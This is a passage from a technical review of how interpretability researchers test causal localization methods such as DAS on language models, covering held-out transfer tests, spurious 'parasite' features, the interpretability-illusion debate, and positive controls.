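Ordinary DAS trains only on swaps that should change the answer, so Iso also tests it on a new kind of counterfactual, swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. Swapping its continent feature changed a city's time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS trains on both kinds of swap, which raised the overall score, but its Iso score is no longer a test on a kind it hasn't seen. All five supervised methods had trouble separating the same pairs of attributes, such as latitude and longitude, which suggests that some failures occur because the model itself ties those attributes together.

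The Entity split also affects where a variable appears to be located. Features for "country" that multi-task DAS found in early layers failed on unseen cities. The Cause score was fairly high from layer 8 onward, and the Iso score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16. One explanation is that the early layers mostly encode which city the text mentions, and the model retrieves the country later.

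### Later results on RAVEL

*HyperDAS* trains a second network to choose the tokens and the subspace from a written description of the attribute. On Llama3-8B it scored 84.7% with a separate network for each type of entity and 80.7% with one network for all types, compared with 76.0% for multi-task DAS. Multi-task DAS scored much higher on this newer model than in the original benchmark, so these scores don't show how far methods have advanced since then.

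The second network had a shortcut that splitting the data by entity or template would not have exposed. If its input showed which attribute the base prompt asks about, it could intervene only when that attribute matched the target. This rule would get a high score on every input, including held-out ones, without finding a subspace for the attribute. *HyperDAS* prevents this by hiding the base prompt's attribute from the second network.

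The network can also score well with the form of intervention used in training but fail with the form used in the final test. During training, it may blend activations from several tokens, but in the final test each base token can receive the activation of only one source token. Three versions of the network, trained with different penalties on blending, all scored about 94% with blended activations, but the versions with no penalty and too large a penalty failed the final test.

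*SAEBench* (2025) adapts RAVEL to SAEs. It uses only cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each, and keeps the 500 entities and 90 templates with the best prediction accuracy. Its skyline, a reference point for a very good score, is 0.87. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 for an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over five training seeds, with 0.698 on Cause and 0.736 on Iso. The 0.717 is well above the 48.6% in the original benchmark, but the model, the entities and the feature selection method all differ, so the gain can't be credited to better SAEs alone.

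### Transfer tests on Alpaca

Wu and colleagues had already used several of the stronger tests in 2023, when they looked for the variables Alpaca uses to decide whether a price lies in a given range. In one, they fitted the subspace with a single range, $5.49 to $8.49, and then tested it on the range $2.51 to $5.51.

This rules out a subspace that only encodes "more than $5.49". Suppose the base price is $2.00 and the source price is $4.00, with the new range. If the subspace encodes "above the lower limit", the swap should change the answer from "no" to "yes". A subspace for "more than $5.49" would have the same value in both runs, so swapping it would change nothing.

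They also put 20 unrelated passages, written by GPT-4, before the instruction. This changes both the context and the position of every later token. The last column of the table is the correlation between the IIA scores at all layers and tokens in the new test and those in the original experiment:

| Test | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New price range | 95% | 95% | 0.94 |
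| Unrelated text added | 84% | 83% | 0.99 |
| "True" and "False" as answers | 84% | 83% | 0.87 |
| Only prompts Alpaca gets right | 100% | 88% | 0.99 |
| Only prompts Alpaca gets wrong | 0% | 71% | 0.84 |

The best IIA is the maximum over many layers and tokens, and Wu and colleagues kept the best of three random seeds, so these numbers are somewhat optimistic. The correlations are harder to explain by luck because they compare the whole pattern of scores. These tests support the claim that Alpaca uses the variables, and the subspace fitted to a random network failed them. But Wu and colleagues tested only one method, so the results don't show whether another method's subspaces would transfer as well.

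### Looking for the carry in addition

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the digit that a model carries from one column to the next. In 4,718 + 1,235 = 5,953, the units add up to 13, so 1 carries into the tens. A matching source problem might have units of 1 and 2, which also give a final 3 but carry nothing. Swapping in the source problem's carry should change only the tens digit, giving 5,943.

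Dalton studied two checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one after supervised finetuning (SFT) and one after all of its training, including reinforcement learning (Full). The method was Boundless DAS, with 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for tuning and 64 for the final test. Dalton used the tuning pairs to choose among four layers, two positions and three random seeds. A swap counted as a success only if the model produced the whole predicted answer:

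| Measure | SFT | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions swapped, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| IIA on tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| IIA on held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The held-out scores are 1 and 8 successes out of 64. The usual margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for such small counts and would put the lower limit for 1/64 below zero. Wilson's interval avoids this:

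[ p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed share, n is 64 and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It gives 0.3% to 8.3% for SFT and 6.5% to 22.8% for Full. Even at the upper limit for Full, more than three quarters of swaps would fail.

Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.03 if we treat the two sets of results as independent, so the checkpoints may well differ. But neither the test nor the intervals account for variation in the search, and another training run could have found a different subspace.

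The tuning scores were also low, so the low held-out scores don't look like overfitting to the tuning pairs. For Full, the held-out score was slightly higher than the tuning score. Either the search missed the carry, or the carry wasn't there.

The method could be at fault, since Dalton tried four of the 32 layers and Boundless DAS can find only linear subspaces. However, replacing whole activations, which doesn't require learning a subspace, didn't work either. At layer 27, Dalton copied the activations at the last eight tokens before the relevant column from one problem to the other, and never got the complete predicted answer on 64 pairs. A poorly fitted rotation therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the carry could still be spread over more tokens or layers.

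The hypothesis could also be wrong because it assumes that the model holds the carry in its activations just before it works out the column. These models were writing out their reasoning, so they may instead read the carry from earlier text, which a swap at a later token leaves unchanged. The written text clearly affects their answers. When Dalton supplied ten complete solutions with wrong answers, SFT repeated all ten wrong answers and Full repeated seven, although both could solve the problems unaided.

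The probe results are also mixed. At the end of the prompt, linear probes predicted the incoming carry with 71% accuracy for SFT and 74% for Full, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the reasoning, accuracy was only 57% for SFT and 61% for Full.

Without written reasoning, the checkpoints answered 99% and 98% of 100 two- and four-digit problems correctly, so inability to add is an unlikely explanation. They must handle carries somehow. They may use a non-linear or widely distributed code, or a procedure with no separate carry variable. Dalton accepts that the experiments can't distinguish these possibilities from limits of the method.

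As a positive control, a researcher could train a network to keep the carry in a known subspace, then run the same search with the same number of pairs. If the search failed there too, the method would be at fault. If it succeeded, the failure on Olmo would more likely come from a wrong hypothesis or from the way Olmo encodes the carry.

### Choosing the layer on test data

Dalton settled the layer, position and seed before using the 64 test pairs. Other studies choose such settings by test score, which leaks information from the test set into the method. Huang and colleagues report each method's highest test score across the layers of Llama2-7B. Feucht and colleagues tried subspaces of up to 8 or 16 dimensions, depending on the task, and kept the one with the best test IIA.

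The resulting error shrinks as the test set grows. Suppose the true IIA is 10% at each of 32 layers and the researcher tests each layer on 64 pairs. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.1 × 0.9/64), or 3.75 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 32 scores will be about 2.07 standard deviations too high on average, so the researcher will report nearly 18%. With 5,000 pairs, the reported score will be about 11%. In practice, the layers share test pairs, so their errors tend to be correlated and the bias is usually smaller.

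RAVEL's test sets are much larger than 64 pairs, since a quarter of the cities alone is 888. Every method could also choose among the same layers, so leakage is unlikely to explain multi-task DAS's 11.5-point lead over the SAE on new entities. It might matter for small differences, such as the 1.5 points between the two kinds of mask.

A three-way split prevents this leakage. The researcher fits the map on training data, uses validation data to choose the layer, subspace size, seed and stopping point, and then scores the chosen map once on test data. MIB provides splits for this purpose.

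The validation data must be new in the same way as the test data. If the validation set has new sentences but cities from the training set, while the test set has new cities, the researcher may choose an early layer where the map can identify each of the training cities. The test score will be poor even if a later layer would have worked. RAVEL's Entity split avoids this by giving the validation set its own entities.

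### Different inputs, different mechanisms

A subspace can fail on new inputs even if it correctly describes the old ones, because the model may handle the two kinds of input differently. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) addresses the same problem for fixes to faults such as hallucination. One fault can have several mechanisms, and a fix for one mechanism may not work on another. The paper therefore uses held-out benchmarks that change the scenario, subject area or format but test the same mechanism.

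This is harder to arrange in localization, where the mechanism is usually what the researcher is trying to discover. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* studies sentences in which a verb's object appears earlier than usual. "I know who the man liked" can end after "liked" because "who" is the object, but "I know that the man liked" still needs a word such as "him". The paper takes seven such constructions, fits one-direction DAS on some of them, and tests it on the others.

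It also uses two controls. One is subject-verb agreement, and the other has the same two answers, a full stop or "him", but the correct one depends on whether the verb takes an object ("liked") or not ("ran"). In single-clause sentences, transfer to held-out constructions was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at every position, so the learned direction does more than push the model towards a full stop.

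Transfer was noticeably weaker for embedded questions and relative clauses, and it didn't seem to cross clause boundaries. The paper suggests that the model may process these two constructions with largely different mechanisms, or that transfer may work better in one direction than the other. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) summarises the pattern as transfer from common constructions, such as questions, to rare ones, such as "Actually, the boy the man liked". Testing transfer only from a rare construction to a common one could therefore understate what they share.

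Refitting can help explain a failed transfer. Suppose a number direction fitted on one sentence frame fails on another. The researcher can fit a new direction on the second frame and test it on that frame with new nouns. If the new direction works, the model probably encodes number differently in the two frames. If it fails but a full-vector swap works, the information is present but the method can't isolate it. If the full-vector swap also fails, the information is probably elsewhere.

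Transfer between tasks is the strongest of these tests when it succeeds. Feucht and colleagues fitted DAS separately on ordinary addition and on questions about months, weekdays and hours in Llama-3.1-8B. They then swapped activations between tasks within the combined subspaces, although no training pair had mixed tasks. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months should produce "February", because 14 is two more than 12. The model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar and clock tasks.

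In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem should produce 14. When the copied subspace came from questions about months, the model answered with the predicted sum, or a number exactly 100 higher, in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. The subspace for months therefore can't just make the names of months more likely. This is good evidence that the tasks share a mechanism for addition, though a feature that the model doesn't normally use could also generalise to new inputs.

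## Spurious matches that pass the controls

A map that has memorised its training examples fails on new inputs, but a simple map can do well on them without finding anything the model uses. It needs only one direction that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. If a swap links the two, it works on every sentence where the first direction still distinguishes the inputs and the second still changes the output, so testing on new nouns won't reveal the problem.

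### Two directions that work only together

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the simplest case. Suppose part of a model has activations with two coordinates, which are (−1, 0) for singular subjects and (1, 0) for plural ones. The first coordinate is causally disconnected, because the later layers don't use it. Each unit of the second raises the log odds of "are" over "is" by 3, but this coordinate is dormant, because it is zero for every real sentence. So this part of the model plays no role in choosing the verb.

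With a singular base and a plural source, swapping either coordinate or both leaves the log odds unchanged. Along the direction (0.707, 0.707), however, the base's coordinate is −0.707 and the source's is 0.707. Swapping along this direction adds 1.414 × (0.707, 0.707) = (1, 1) to the base, which gives (0, 1). The log odds rise by 3, which multiplies the odds by about 20. With base and source exchanged, the result is (0, −1) and the log odds fall by 3. If both subjects have the same number, nothing changes. The direction therefore gives the right result for every kind of pair. DAS can use the same arithmetic to switch between "dog" and "give" in CausalGym's control task, but here the outputs are the correct verbs, so the result looks like a discovery.

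Transformers have plenty of disconnected directions. Each layer of GPT-2 Small includes an MLP block with a hidden vector of 3,072 numbers, which a matrix reduces to 768. The matrix's nullspace therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes to the hidden vector within it have no effect on the block's output. One test is to remove the part of a direction that lies in the nullspace, then swap along what remains. If most of the effect disappears, the original swap relied on a difference that doesn't reach the later layers.

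Makelov and colleagues tried this on indirect object identification, where the variable is again the order of the two names. They fitted one-direction DAS at two places in layer 8, the MLP block's hidden vector and the residual stream. Earlier work had found that this MLP block contributes little to the task. The fall in log odds is measured relative to the model's original preference for the correct name, so a fall of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the other name on average:

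| What the swap replaces | MLP: fall in log odds | MLP: answers switched | Residual stream: fall in log odds | Residual stream: answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| DAS direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Ignored part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP block, removing the ignored part of the DAS direction eliminates most of its effect, and swapping the whole vector slightly strengthens the original answer. In the residual stream, removing the ignored part barely changes the effect. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later component, so "ignored" there means ignored by three attention heads that copy the correct name.

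Memorised names can't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences had new names, objects, places and templates. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. The residual-stream direction has independent support. Its cosine with the direction that most shifts the three heads' attention from one name to the other is 0.78, compared with typically about 0.03 for two random directions.

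### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, partly because the nullspace test can also rule out a good direction.

Their example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output, twice the second value plus the third, equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third neuron as the faithful direction and (0.707, 0.707, 0) as the illusory one. Removing the nullspace component from the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping along this remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5. The output moves only 20% of the way from 1 to 5, so the faithful direction fails the test.

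This calculation uses a vector shorter than one. At length one, the remainder is (0, 0.894, 0.447), the swap adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output is the full 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should make the loss larger, but it removes the loss. The rescaled test still doesn't separate the two directions. This network's output depends on only one direction, so the illusory direction leaves the same remainder and also passes. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between illusory and faithful directions is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden layer can give the illusory direction the faithful one's role.

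The reply argues more broadly that overlap with the nullspace is normal. Activations vary with the input in ways that partly have no effect on later layers, so an accurate description of that variation will include some directions without an effect. The GPT-2 results support this: a random direction in the MLP block would have about 0.87 of its length in the nullspace, compared with 0.65 for the DAS direction. Overlap alone is therefore no reason for suspicion. The loss of effect in the table is a better reason, especially since the whole-vector swap had no useful effect.

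Wu and colleagues also consider the MLP effect too weak to matter. They regard an IIA of about 4% as a failure to find anything, and a large relative fall in log odds needn't change the answer. If the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log odds halve but the prediction stays the same. GPT-2 starts with much higher average odds, 33 to 1. A 46.7% fall in log odds would reduce them to about 6.5 to 1, and Makelov and colleagues argue that three such components together would switch the answer. The effect is real, but a researcher who relied on IIA would not have claimed to find name order in this block.

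Makelov and colleagues got stronger effects on facts in the larger GPT2-XL. They found directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the effect again disappeared without the nullspace part. But Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to and tested on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may do no more than return the source's answer. This experiment therefore lacked a held-out test, while the other generalised to new sentences but rarely changed the answer.

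### What makes a parasite feature possible

*Parasite Features* reports spurious matches that have strong effects on held-out inputs. These matches also occur in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had considered less prone to them.

The direction that tells the inputs apart doesn't have to be disconnected. A model needs a subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", so later layers do read it. It just shouldn't affect the choice between "is" and "are". The definitions therefore don't mention the nullspace:

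- A discriminative direction u separates two classes of input. The coordinate along u is above D for every activation in one class and below −D for every activation in the other.
- A steering direction v controls the output. The model gives one output whenever the coordinate along v is above S and another whenever it is below −S.

An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses differences along u to push activations along v, although the model's own computation doesn't connect the two. The paper has no general test for such a connection, but it offers two conditions that should usually be enough to rule one out: the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, or moving along u doesn't shift the boundary that v controls.

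With a rotation, DAS measures a difference along a direction and pushes along the same direction. An invertible linear map can measure along u and push along a different vector w:

new activation = f(b) + ((f(s) − f(b)) · u) w, where u · w = 1.

The condition u · w = 1 ensures that the swap sets the base's coordinate along u to the source's. If u and v are perpendicular, w = u + kv satisfies this condition for any number k, and the swap moves the activation k times as far along v as along u.

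A successful swap needs k to be large enough to change the output when the classes differ, but small enough to leave it alone when they match. Three quantities of the ordinary activations set these limits. M is the largest coordinate along v, ignoring its sign. G is the smallest distance between any such coordinate, again ignoring its sign, and the threshold S. R is the largest difference along u between two activations of the same class. The theorem says that a suitable map exists if u and v aren't parallel and

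G / R > (M + S) / 2D.

Suppose, for example, that a model adds two-digit numbers. Its coordinate along u is between 0.55 and 0.95 if adding the units digits produces a carry, and between −0.95 and −0.55 otherwise, so D can be 0.5 and R is 0.4. The coordinate along v normally stays between −1 and 1, but the model's answer rises by ten if this coordinate goes above 3 and falls by ten if it goes below −3. Then M = 1, S = 3 and G = 2. The left side of the condition is 2/0.4 = 5 and the right side is 4/1 = 4, so the condition holds and k can be 4.5. If only the source has a carry, the push along v is at least 1.1 × 4.5 = 4.95, which is enough to pass 3 even from −1. If both have a carry, the push is at most 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8, which can't reach 3 even from 1.

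The proof shows that swaps within a class leave the network's output unchanged. That output matches the hypothesised algorithm's only if the network gives the algorithm's answer on unaltered inputs, as it does for addition.

A similar theorem holds for rotations, so ordinary DAS can also find spurious matches, but only under stricter conditions. A rotation can't amplify a difference, and it can pass on at most half of a difference along u to a perpendicular direction v. The theorem therefore requires D > M + S, and the within-class spreads along u and v must add up to less than 2G. In the example, D would have to be above 4 instead of 0.5.

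### Gender that controls verbs

The paper tests a map slightly more flexible than a rotation. The map rotates the whole activation, applies an invertible linear step to the first two coordinates, and swaps one of them. Fitting it means choosing one direction to measure along and another to push along. In pythia-1b, this gives 2 × 2,047 = 4,094 degrees of freedom, twice as many as one-direction DAS.

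The first task is deliberately nonsensical. It requires "The man next to the counter" to continue with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". Both subjects are singular, so a model trained on English shouldn't link gender to the verb. The maps were trained on 400 pairs at the subject's last token and tested on 50 new ones. In pythia-1b, the more flexible map had a strong effect in many layers, and its effect was larger than the rotation's.

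The rotation was not harmless either. These are the log odds-ratios at the best layer of two other models:

| Model | Rotation | Rotation and linear step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5b | 2.03 | 2.83 |

In GPT-2 Medium, ordinary one-direction DAS used gender to shift the odds between singular and plural verbs by a factor of about 13. The paper leaves open whether this is a parasite feature, but it is hard to see what real mechanism could produce the effect.

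This parasite would mislead nobody, because no one would propose that gender controls verb number. The second task is more worrying because its hypothesis is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right, and MIB includes the carried 1 as a candidate variable. The base might be "The sum of 27 and 64 is", with a carry, and the source "The sum of 18 and 11 is", without one. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81.

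A search over rotations can't find this variable. A researcher might conclude that the model encodes it in a more complicated way and try a more flexible map. With the two-dimensional linear step, the search succeeds on 1,000 held-out problems after training on 34,400 pairs.

But the paper also trained the same kind of map to make a carry change the answer by each whole number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. With 7, for example, the swap above should give 84. Every version was at least 96.6% accurate. No sensible addition algorithm has a carry worth 7, so the success with 10 isn't evidence that the model uses the variable.

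A third task shows that testing on new vocabulary doesn't rule out spurious matches. Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding." The map learned to switch the sentiment according to whether the noun was about entertainment or food, which should be irrelevant. Even with nouns and adjectives that never appeared in training, the swap made the target label 37 times as likely relative to the other label. Swaps between two nouns of the same category also shifted the sentiment, which shouldn't happen with a real variable.

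### Mapping the plane and removing it

The linear step acts on a plane, so the paper could map the effect of each point. It moved randomly chosen test prompts to points across the plane and recorded how the output changed.

For ordinary number agreement in pythia-1b, singular and plural sentences each lie in the region where the model produces the matching verb form. One direction can both separate the sentences and steer the verb. Addition problems with and without a carry separate along one diagonal, but they all lie in a central region where the answer doesn't change. The regions where the answer rises or falls by ten are at opposite ends of the other diagonal.

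The positions of the prompts are better evidence than the perpendicular diagonals, because an invertible linear map can make any two non-parallel directions perpendicular. If the plane holds the carry, moving a problem without a carry to where problems with a carry lie should raise its answer by ten, but it changed nothing. The same pattern appears in Makelov and colleagues' two-dimensional case, where swapping both coordinates has no effect but swapping along one well-chosen direction has a large effect.

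The paper also ablated the plane, which tests whether it is necessary, whereas a swap tests whether changing it is enough to change the output. Removing the plane at layer 20 lowered Llama's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes gave 99.12% ± 0.13 over ten trials. If the units digits are random, 45 of every 100 additions need a carry, so a model that lost its only record of the carry and assumed there was none would fall to about 55%. The actual drop was only 0.3 percentage points, although this is larger than the variation among random planes.

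A small drop in accuracy is good evidence against the plane, but not proof, because language models can compensate for a missing component. A second pathway may hold a copy of the carry, or may become active only when the first one stops working. In either case, the model could use the plane in ordinary addition and still add almost as accurately without it.

The successful swaps somewhat limit the backup explanation, because a backup would have to correct the model when the carry is missing but not when it is wrong. A backup that responds only to a missing signal could do this, but a second copy that is always active should also have resisted the swap. Ablation can't help with the gender task, since the model doesn't do that task.

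### Several explanations with perfect scores

A parasite feature is a single wrong match. A different problem arises when many matches score equally well, so we can't use the score to choose between them. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the criteria of mechanistic interpretability determine a unique explanation.

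One study trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes whether exactly one of p and q is true. One algorithm for this computes "p or q" and "p and q", then checks that the first is true and the second false. Another computes "p but not q" and "q but not p", then checks whether either is true. The two algorithms have different intermediate variables, so saying that the network implements one is a different claim from saying that it implements the other.

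Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match their variables to neurons with an IIA of 100%, excluding matches that merely extended others. Both algorithms had such matches. The researchers also searched in the opposite order, starting with parts of the network that could do the task alone. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

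As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for language models. The task has only four distinct inputs, so there are only 16 pairs of base and source inputs, which many explanations can satisfy. The same algorithm in two places also counts as two incompatible explanations. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, which suggests that fewer explanations fit a network with richer behaviour. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes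 handwritten zeros from ones.

Two localization methods can choose different subspaces and both get perfect scores, so their disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. Any subspace that works on new inputs may be enough for someone who wants to control the model, but someone who claims that the model stores number in a particular place needs evidence against the alternatives.

### Networks with a known mechanism

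As a positive control, researchers can test whether a method finds the right answer and rejects wrong ones in a network known to use a certain algorithm. This can reveal missed discoveries as well as false ones, whereas an untrained network can reveal only false ones.

As positive controls, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to use different algorithms for the same logical task. Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both networks, but a RevNet could not distinguish the two algorithms.

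A score on a positive control still has to be compared with the score of an intervention that does nothing. Suppose an algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C", then checks whether either is true. If A, B and C are independent and each true half the time, swapping "A and B" changes the correct answer in a quarter of cases, so doing nothing would give an IIA of 75%.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, apply the idea to the scores themselves. They assembled ten systems with accepted high-level explanations, including a simulated gas, a predator-prey population, and a 1970s microprocessor. They also made invalid versions of each, for example by changing the explanation or how it maps onto the system. A good metric should give the valid version low error and the invalid ones high error. Of more than 30 metrics, only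 causal ones reliably separated the valid versions from the invalid ones.

IIA was not among the best. In six further experiments, each with one carefully chosen flaw, it detected only two. IIA compares only final outputs, so it can miss an error in an intermediate variable. It also doesn't test whether the parts that an explanation leaves out are irrelevant.

Causal abstraction error, the metric that Méloux and colleagues propose, detected all six flaws. It intervenes on several variables at once and compares intermediate variables as well as outputs. It also puts random values into the parts the explanation leaves out, and counts any resulting change as an error. Without this last step, it missed two flaws, including a hidden common cause.

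In a language model, replacing everything outside the number direction with random values would do too much damage. In pythia-1b, that is 2,047 of the residual stream's 2,048 dimensions, which carry all the other information about the sentence. Researchers could instead use a pair of sentences that differ only in number, keep the base's coordinate along the number direction, and take the rest of the activation from the source. The verb shouldn't change if the direction holds all the information about number at that site, but it should move towards the source's verb if there is a backup copy. With the illusory direction from the two-dimensional example, this swap gives (0, −1), so the log odds move by 3 away from the source's verb. The sign of the effect could therefore help to distinguish a spurious match from a redundant one.

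The benchmark provides little evidence about learned language models because its only neural network is a small transformer that ranks the items in a list, and a compiler set its weights. Only two of the ten systems had any left-out parts to test, although the six extra experiments added more. Méloux and colleagues also note that their metric doesn't rule out a contrived map complex enough to pass.

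Rarer errors should take more interventions to detect in other systems too, because the number needed depends on how often an explanation fails and not on the type of system. About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the invalid explanations. But in the transformer, one wrong explanation failed only when the first item was the smallest, and the number of interventions needed to detect it grew in proportion to the length of the list. If an explanation fails on 1% of inputs, it takes about 300 random interventions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

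A method that can't find a variable in a network built to contain it is unlikely to do better in Llama. Passing such a positive control is weaker evidence, because compiled networks and networks trained to keep each variable in fixed neurons lack the many correlated directions that make parasite features possible. A harder control would be to train a language model to keep grammatical number in a known subspace, while leaving gender and other properties in the same activations, and then check whether the method finds the subspace the model uses.
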